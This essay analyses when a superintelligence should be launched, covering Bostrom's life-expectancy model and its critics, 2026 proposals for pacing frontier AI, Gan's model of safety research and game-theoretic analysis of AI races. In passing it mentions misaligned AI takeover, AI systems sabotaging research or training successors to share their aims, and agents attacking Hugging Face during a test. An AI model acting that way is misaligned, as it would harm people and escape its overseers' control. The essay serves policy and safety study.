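Tax reforms, public funds and safety research all take years, and people will die during that time. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, so if a superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it was launched, delaying it by a year would lead to 62 million deaths. If the superintelligence instead killed everyone, about 8.2 billion people would die. Judged only by the number of deaths, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone being killed by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

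Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing, which compares humanity to a heart patient considering surgery, counts years of life rather than deaths. A count of deaths ignores how long the survivors would live.

### Launch or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. Without a launch, he assumes that people alive now would live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

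With a chance of failure x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97 per cent. If a successful launch gave people only 60 more years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to reverse, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. The general condition for launching is:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 is the rate after a successful launch. A constant death rate is 1 divided by life expectancy, so a life expectancy of 40 years makes m0 1/40, and one of 1,400 years makes m1 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If life became twice as good, the break-even risk in the 60-year case would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

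Bostrom calls the 1,400-year estimate conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But it is conservative only if medicine can reverse ageing, which nobody has shown it can do. He has told a critic that 97 per cent is the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that he does not mean such a risk is acceptable.

### How long to wait

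If safety research reduces the danger, people can do better by launching later. Suppose the risk of catastrophe shrinks at a steady rate k. The average person's life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + k)

If each year of research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk (k = 0.1), waiting stops helping once the risk falls to about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would lose about as many lives as it saved. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes about nine and a half years to fall to 19 per cent. Launching at once would give people an average of 700 more years, and waiting until then would give them about 900.

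Bostrom's own table has a wait of 9.4 years for this case. The small difference arises because he assumes that the risk falls by 10 per cent each year, which his appendix converts to a continuous rate of 0.105. The launch then comes at a risk of 18.6 per cent. Other assumptions give very different waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
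| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

These figures are Bostrom's, except the one in the top right-hand cell. He prints 14.3 years there, the same as in the cell beside it, but his formula gives 31.4, so his entry looks like a misprint.

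The longest waits are justified when safety research makes slow but useful progress. If progress is very fast, the danger is soon small and there is little reason to keep waiting. If there is almost no progress, waiting barely reduces the danger, while people keep dying.

The result is less sensitive to the figure of 1,400 years than it looks. Putting other lifespans into the formula, with k at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, gives:

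| Years left after a successful launch | Break-even risk, launch or never | Risk at the best launch date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 7% | 20 years |
| 120 | 67% | 13% | 13 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 20% | 9 years |

Someone who thinks 1,400 years is far too low has almost no extra reason to hurry. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure many diseases but not stop ageing should want to wait about twice as long. The second row roughly matches Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan for someone now 30.

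### Too many deaths, too soon

Bostrom's model assumes a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year before the launch, which is too high and makes the model favor launching too early. At that rate, about 200 million people in today's population would die each year. The actual number, based on his own daily figure, is 62 million, or about 0.76 per cent.

The mismatch comes from assuming the same chance of death every year. This assumption gives the right average of 40 years but spreads deaths evenly over time. Most people now alive will die when they are old, so few of them would die in the first years of a delay.

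Bostrom does not run the model with the actual death rate of 0.76 per cent. At that rate, with k still at 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that takes about 20 years instead of nine and a half. The true wait would be a few years shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, using the actual death rate changes the wait as much as cutting the prize from 1,400 years to 60.

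### Impatience and caution

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many people care less about things that are further off, and economists represent this with a discount rate. Bostrom uses 3 per cent a year as his middle case. This rate covers only impatience, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying first.

Discounting future years greatly reduces the value of a much longer life. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted ones, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The life expected with superintelligence is then worth less than twice an ordinary one, so the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety improves by 10 per cent a year, discounting raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If safety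 improves by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

A better life after the launch favours a shorter wait. If each year is twice as good as a year now, the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years. But with risk falling by 10 per cent a year, people should still wait if the risk is above 34 per cent, however good the new life would be, because waiting improves their chance of getting it. When the gain in quality is large enough, a higher discount rate can even favour an earlier launch, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

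People also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. To account for this, he values each extra year a little less than the one before. The strength of the effect depends on a number, γ, which he sets at 0.26 based on health economics studies. A life 35 times as long then counts as about 14 times as valuable, and the 6.7-year wait becomes 8.4 years.

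A γ of 0.26 implies mild caution. Someone with that value would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for doubling her remaining life. The highest value Bostrom tries is 0.35, which lowers the acceptable chance of death to about 36 per cent. The studies used questions about lifespans people can imagine having, so it is hard to know how far their results apply to a bet on living for centuries.

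### A pause once AGI exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope their methods carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress at that point, followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for three and a half months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and then at 5 per cent again. If the risk of launching today is 50 per cent, it will be about 39 per cent when AGI arrives, 27 per cent three and a half months later, and 20 per cent a year after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which ends when the rate returns to 5 per cent.

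Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the development of AGI too. In the same scenario, it is best to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. On his assumptions, the five years saved outweigh the six extra percentage points of risk. His general result, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that it is best to reach AGI quickly and then take time before launching it.

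The advice depends on two assumptions that a rapid transition would make less plausible. The first is that the burst of safety progress would be just as large if people reached AGI in a rush, even though they would have had less time to develop the methods and train the people needed. The second is that AI is dangerous only at launch, so researchers can study the finished system without risk. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch. If a system is dangerous during testing, a pause at that stage carries a risk that the calculation omits.

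A fixed pause is also cruder than a decision that depends on what researchers find. In another version of the model, the decision-maker starts with no idea whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The test can expose a very risky system, but it barely distinguishes a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, a single pass would shift the odds to only 53 to 47 in favour of the lower risk.

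Even these weak tests help. In one scenario they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another they allow a launch two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### If fewer people were dying

Waiting would do less harm if medicine improved in the meantime. Suppose doctors became confident that within five years they could slow age-related decline by 90 per cent without deploying AGI. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year delay would then harm people alive today about as much as a delay of less than ten years would now, because most of them could still expect to live through it.

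In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. It rises to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the post-launch level as soon as AGI exists. With that fall in death rates and a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best pause would be 7.4 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent, or 22 years at 1.5 per cent.

This makes narrow medical AI a partial alternative to rushing to superintelligence. Every treatment that specialised systems help deliver reduces the number of people who would die waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom doubts these gains would come early, and he thinks near-AGI systems are more likely to raise death rates, for example by making bioweapons easier to produce or provoking a major war. But he doesn't estimate the chance of a breakthrough against ageing in the next few decades, although such a breakthrough could change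 the best date for superintelligence more than most of the factors he models in detail.

### The old, the sick and the poor

An average date hides a conflict between people of different ages. The formula for the best launch date also works for one person, using her own chance of dying in the coming year. With k at 0.1 and rough death rates for rich countries, it gives:

| Age | Chance of dying this year | Risk at which she should stop waiting |
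|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 0% |
| 60 | 1% | 8% |
| 85 | 10% | 50% |

The healthy 20-year-old's death rate is already as low as superintelligence is supposed to make it, so she gains nothing from an early launch until she is older, unless she also expects it to improve her life. The 85-year-old has little time to wait for a safer system. Bostrom draws the same conclusion about who should want to hurry, though these figures are not his. He also includes people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

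Bostrom builds on this with an argument from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off than others, their interests deserve extra weight, and their interests favour an earlier launch. The argument also holds for poor countries. Their populations are younger, but Bostrom finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

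Whether old people are worse off depends on whether one counts the years they have left or the years they have already lived. An 80-year-old has few years left, but she has lived far longer than a child who may die at ten. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let either live to 50. If there is only one dose, he says, the 10-year-old doesn't have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less.

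He takes more seriously the view that about 70 years make a full life, which would favour the young and a later launch. He replies that long life seems less valuable now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might remove. Many old people also value their lives even as they are. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

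That is a good reply to the claim that long life has little value. But the prioritarian argument also assumes that the worst-off would receive the treatment, which is a larger weakness. Poor people waited years for HIV drugs after rich countries had them. If a superintelligence arrived before anyone had arranged to share its benefits, a poor farmer would face the full risk of catastrophe for a cure she might not live to receive. Giving her interests extra weight would then be a reason to arrange how the benefits will be shared before superintelligence arrives.

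### What if only some people benefit?

Bostrom assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life, and he leaves most questions of distribution out of his paper. The model can easily be changed to test this assumption, though the following figures are not his.

Suppose people have 40 years left to live without a launch, and a successful launch would give one in ten of them 1,400 years and the rest no extra time. Average remaining life after a success would be 176 years, so launching raises the average as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 77 per cent. But nine people in ten gain nothing from a success, so any risk makes launching a loss for them. Choosing by the average could therefore mean accepting a gamble that most of the people exposed to it should refuse.

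At a risk of 19 per cent, the other nine would break even if success gave them a little over nine more years of life. At 5 per cent, they would need only about two. So a launch could serve nearly everyone even if the benefits were very unequal, as long as everyone got some benefit and the risk was low.

A delay in receiving the treatment matters much less than being excluded from it. If everyone had to wait ten years after the launch, the break-even risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall only from 97 to 96 per cent.

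The model also treats two different disasters alike. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the risk of catastrophe represent the share of the population that dies. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, objected that nearly everyone would find it monstrous to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet killing 97 per cent would at least leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons to distinguish between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. That distinction is reasonable, but it means life expectancy alone can't settle whether a launch is acceptable.

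### What people care about besides their own survival

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. In his view, launching superintelligence anyway, on the grounds that they had misunderstood their own interests, would be extreme paternalism. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

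Häggström has no survey to support his guess, and people do accept operations that carry a 1 per cent risk of death. But a patient who chooses such an operation risks only her own life. Someone might accept a large risk of death for the chance of a very long life, and still think it wrong to impose that risk on everyone else.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a way to escape responsibility, since the paper can encourage haste while Bostrom disowns the conclusion. The complaint has some basis. In the version on his website, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, even on very pessimistic assumptions. In the LessWrong version, he writes only that this becomes "plausible". The second wording fits the results better, because at a 3 per cent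 discount rate with no change in quality, the recommended waits in the paper's table are decades long when risk is high and safety progress is slow.

On LessWrong, another commenter objected that the calculation leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He compared it to one faction in a "moral parliament", whose position is worth working out even if other factions should also have votes. He also said that most technology is already a mystery to most of its users, and suggested that AI could help people understand the world better.

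Bostrom thinks people's concerns for family members roughly cancel out. An old woman who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man might want an earlier one for his grandparents' sake. These concerns may cancel out among people alive today, but unborn grandchildren can't want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake.

Even modest concern for descendants could change the date substantially. With k at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, waiting 20 years instead of nine and a half would lower the existing population's life expectancy by about a tenth, from 900 to 807 years, and cut the chance of extinction from 19 to 7 per cent. Anyone willing to give up a tenth of such a long life for that reduction in risk should prefer the longer wait.

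A third commenter applied the same reasoning to a medieval king with an elixir that has a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and otherwise kills them all. Under the simple model, he should use it if his subjects have 40 years left, because a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average. People today are presumably glad that no one had that choice. Another participant replied that most people do care mainly about those already alive, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. But people can have fewer children and still care whether there are future generations.

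### Counting future people

The impersonal view counts future people's interests directly, rather than only as far as people alive today care about them. Bostrom originally meant to analyse the best date from that view too, but put it off to keep the paper short.

Bostrom had already set out the main idea in "Astronomical Waste" in 2003. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* gives his estimate that a future in which people spread through space could support far more than 10^23 lives. The eight billion people alive today are a tiny fraction of that number. If such a future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it, so it would be worth waiting up to ten million years to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters more than speed rests on this kind of arithmetic.

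A delay that long makes sense only if nothing else is likely to destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers that build up while people wait. In a simple version of this trade-off, Bostrom's formula still applies, but the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation replaces the death rate. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and k is 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, this takes 39 years, and more than two billion people would die in the meantime. If the yearly chance is 0.3 per cent, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI is about 3 per cent, in line with the paper's finding that humanity might rationally accept risks of a few per cent.

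Each date is reasonable given its assumptions. People who hold the person-affecting view, which counts only those alive today, compare the danger of AI with a person's chance of dying, while people who hold the impersonal view compare it with humanity's chance of extinction. A person's chance of dying is many times larger, so people who count only the living should be much more willing to hurry.

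Some critics deny that the impersonal view favours delay. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts an AI catastrophe with a giant asteroid impact, which would end humanity and prevent any later civilisation from arising. AI systems that displaced people might build their own civilisation. If their experiences were as valuable as ours, a utilitarian who is indifferent to species would consider the loss much smaller than the loss from an asteroid. But nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or have good lives, and someone who wants humanity in particular to continue would not accept them as a replacement. On any view, the people alive at the time would still have been killed or pushed aside.

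### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones considered the question in terms of income in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Running it longer makes people richer but adds to the total risk. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

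A small example, which is not taken from Jones, shows why. Economists again use γ for this, now applied to income instead of years of life. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Suppose a year of life is worth six times what a person spends in it, and that AI would change either incomes or lifespans, with a single risk of killing everyone at the start. The highest acceptable risk would be:

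| What a successful AI brings | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the income | 28% | 13% |
| A thousand times the income | 54% | 14% |
| Twice as many years, same income | 50% | 50% |

When γ is 2, people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming a thousand times as rich, so they should not risk much for it. Extra years of life don't lose value like this, because each new year is as good as the last. This explains Jones's finding that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces death rates. It is also why Bostrom's case for haste depends so heavily on longer life. The first two rows apply if superintelligence brings wealth without curing ageing. People in extreme poverty would gain more from the extra income than these figures show, since the example starts from someone whose life is already worth a great deal to her.

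In Bostrom's model, all the risk from the AI comes at launch and falls with each year of preparation, while in Jones's it builds up for as long as the AI runs. A real superintelligence could pose both risks. If it still had a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year after a successful launch, people could expect to live about 93 more years instead of 1,400. The break-even risk at launch would fall from 97 to 57 per cent, and the best wait, with k at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, would rise from nine and a half years to about 15.

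## Can the transition be slowed, and would the extra time help?

Waiting for a safer launch makes sense only if someone can make developers wait and researchers use the time well. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company stopped.

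By the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic called on developers to build a mechanism for jointly slowing or temporarily stopping their work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They wanted the option because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

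Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. A moratorium would halt that growth, at least above some level of capability.

### How the proposals would work

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, like an employee's, to check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, though it would not slow development by itself. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, whose compliance would be harder to check.

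The AI Futures Project had already published more specific rules in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options, which they call tentative. The last column of the table draws on Gan, who considers what a regulator would have to observe:

| Option | Example | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That no chips train or improve models |
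| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips, and whether it publishes the safety work |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The minimum shares leave 5 per cent of computing power for research on more capable models. Gan's scenario assumes that companies normally spend half on such research, and that quadrupling the computing power doubles its speed. On those assumptions, the rule would at first slow the research by about two-thirds. Because safety research must be published, a company that disguised capability research as safety work would be giving it to its competitors. Auditors therefore do not have to decide what counts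 as safety research.

The rule on older models directly slows recursive self-improvement. It would also delay the point when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk cap would be best if governments could run it well, since it would let companies move quickly wherever they could do so safely. But assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody can measure, and a cap of 1 per cent a month is not very strict. Three companies that each stayed at the cap for a year would together create about a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe.

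The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes slowing companies down only if automated AI research crosses thresholds that experts have set in advance. Companies could then shift chips and staff to spreading existing AI. For people with unmet needs, this might be better in the short run than continuing at full speed, because chips that would have trained the next model could run the current one for clinics and schools.

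Supporters of a moratorium want a firmer limit. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports doing so. Sanders and Casar's bill would make the ban permanent, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban on superintelligence alone could allow work on medical systems like AlphaFold to continue. However, a ban that took effect only once a system was superintelligent would come too late, so regulators would have to stop development at some earlier level and justify that choice.

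### Steps taken by December 2026

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says the evaluators aren't getting the full access the companies promised. He thinks such access is expensive and awkward because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that crossed a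 capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei does not propose threshold values.

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, though Amodei said it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

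Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of engineers to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, so the company will make up some of the delay. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Some of the extra time can therefore go to ordinary engineering, which helps even if alignment research makes little progress.

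OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours and proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would restrict its eventual capability, but not necessarily how quickly it reached that level.

The US government has concentrated on monitoring. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed on dates for carrying out an accord they had signed in September. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. Neither deadline limits how fast the companies improve their models. Anthropic's waiting period and training delay are voluntary, and Amodei thinks only a law would make every company comply.

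### What a year of safety research might buy

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. In his model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research on capability and research on safety. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later system:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

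Each time S grows by 0.69, the combined danger from running the current system and advancing to a more capable one halves.

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The company starts with half its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. The regulator caps the combined hazard from all companies at just under 5 per cent a month and allows every milestone to arrive up to 12 months late.

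Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard alone would be about 57 times the cap, so the company must halve that hazard 5.8 times. If all its computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take a little over 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay, but it also needs computing power to develop the system.

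Gan proposes doing the safety research first. The company works only on safety for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of the total and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as Gan's central estimate. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

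That last figure makes the plan look easier than it would be. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, so a hospital that relied on the company's models would have to manage without them, and the company would have to survive without sales. The loss is only 13 per cent because computing power and model quality grow so fast that the early months contribute little to a five-year total. If the regulator knew that Gan's central estimate of productivity was right, the company could keep both promises with 7.5 months of safety research at the start and a loss of 4.1 per cent.

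The central estimate is a judgement. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of risk caps would lower the chance of a misaligned AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent, and Gan calculated how productive safety research would have to be if a 12-month pause achieved the same reduction. The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the permitted delay are also the forecasters' judgements. Gan notes that another group of forecasters, Samotsvety, put the chance at 25 per cent by 2100, and that AI researchers' median estimates are lower than that.

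The result depends heavily on the guess about how productive safety research is. If the risk at full speed stays at 75 per cent and the company follows the same plan, Gan's equations give roughly a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe when safety research is as productive as he estimates, 12 per cent when it is half as productive, and a third when it is a quarter as productive. (These figures are not his.) If safety research achieves nothing, the chance stays at about 75 per cent and the year's wait brings no benefit. The plan also depends on what researchers learn from the first system still applying to much more capable ones. If some of that knowledge goes out of date, the first year helps less.

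Companies could do more safety research without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a case in which they take the extra computing power from customers and leave capability research alone. If companies do most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the starting estimate is 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. This is a large improvement for a small sacrifice, and no company would have to fall behind its rivals in capability. It still leaves far more risk than the year-long delay does.

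### Would rivals slow down too?

The 12 months of permitted delay represent the time a rival would need to catch up. If a rival needed only six months, the company would have 24 months in total. It could then keep both promises only if safety research were at least 72 per cent as productive as Gan estimates, compared with 57 per cent in the original scenario.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when a moratorium would be in a country's own interest. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A racing country that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, in which case both countries lose C.

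Suppose the two are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and both are moderately uncertain about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing against a rival that pauses then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. The paper's formula gives each country these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Its best choice |
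|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Race |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Do what the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 | Pause |

In the first row, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the last row, pausing is better whatever the other does, so a moratorium doesn't require the countries to trust each other. In between, when C is about 0.8 to 2.2, a country should do whatever it expects its rival to do.

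A government that believed losing control would kill its whole population should put C well above 3. The usual claim that self-interest forces countries to race therefore holds only if they think the catastrophe would be fairly mild or won't happen. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are taking the danger more seriously, citing expert warnings, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of national AI safety institutes. But governments can attend summits and open institutes without giving up any advantage, so this is weak evidence about what they would do in a race.

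The game also makes a pause look better than a real one might be. In the game, pausing removes all danger of losing control, and one of the two countries still ends up with a safe superintelligence. The countries choose only once, so the game can't show whether they would keep to a pause after a year or two.

Another problem arises when one country is ahead. Suppose C is 1 and the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both countries race or both pause. The leader does better by pausing whatever its rival does, but the rival does better by racing. Many Americans fear that the United States would pause while China raced.

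ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to worry less that China would overtake the US if American companies slowed down. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American companies would use up part of the US lead but probably not all of it. Lifland and colleagues agree that slowing US companies would slow China too. If China did overtake the US, however, it would still be ahead even though it could no longer save effort by following.

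When each country's best choice depends on what the other does, each needs to know that the other has really stopped. Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their model and accept that a moratorium could be unworkable without it. Inspectors would have to find the large data centres, confirm that nobody was using them to train a forbidden model, and catch any cheat before the training finished. Gan cites research suggesting that large concentrations of chips are detectable, that monitoring the chips can verify compliance with rules on big training runs, and that cloud companies can tell training from ordinary use. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, because the same experiment can serve both.

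A complete halt to large training runs would be easier to verify than most kinds of slowdown, though governments would find it harder to accept. But verification would become harder over time. As software improves, developers need fewer chips to train a model of a given ability, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller data centres.

### Does pacing only postpone the danger?

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that if an intelligence explosion is possible, slowing AI progress would delay it by only a few years. Halving the rate of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt could prevent it, and he does not believe anyone could arrange one. He argues that once the explosion began, human alignment research would immediately fall behind, and the AI systems would decide their own aims.

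Supporters of pacing could accept most of this and still want the extra years. The systems that start an intelligence explosion will already have aims shaped by their training. If those systems do the later alignment work, it matters a great deal how well people aligned them beforehand. Two more years of productive research could improve that. If the research is unproductive, Smith's objection is at its strongest and Gan's plan achieves nothing.

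A speed limit on recursive self-improvement could also slow the explosion itself. The runaway growth in the model with r at 1.5 depends on each improvement immediately speeding up the search for the next. This could not happen if every new system had to wait 60 days before joining the research. Progress might still be extremely fast, but people would have 60 days to examine each system before it helped build another. The rule would have to bind every developer capable of starting an explosion, because a single secret project could defeat it.

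### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom favours a short pause in many of his scenarios, but he lists several ways it could backfire, including by shifting the work to countries with weaker rules. If Chinese progress depends on American progress as much as ChinaTalk argues, that shift would take longer than people fear. But researchers can emigrate, and a country that welcomed them might soon catch up. A short pause gives them less reason to leave than a ban with no end date.

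Bostrom also worries that armed forces might take over the work. One remedy is to apply the same rules to government laboratories, since chips in a military data centre can train the same models as chips in a commercial one. But governments are least willing to admit foreign inspectors to those sites, so they may accept a pause on commercial AI much sooner than one on military AI.

A temporary halt might also become permanent, in which case people would lose whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for them. Italy stopped building nuclear power stations in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, under a moratorium that was supposed to last about five years, and it has not opened one since. Other halts have ended sooner. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met in California the following year, agreed on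 safety rules and resumed the work, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

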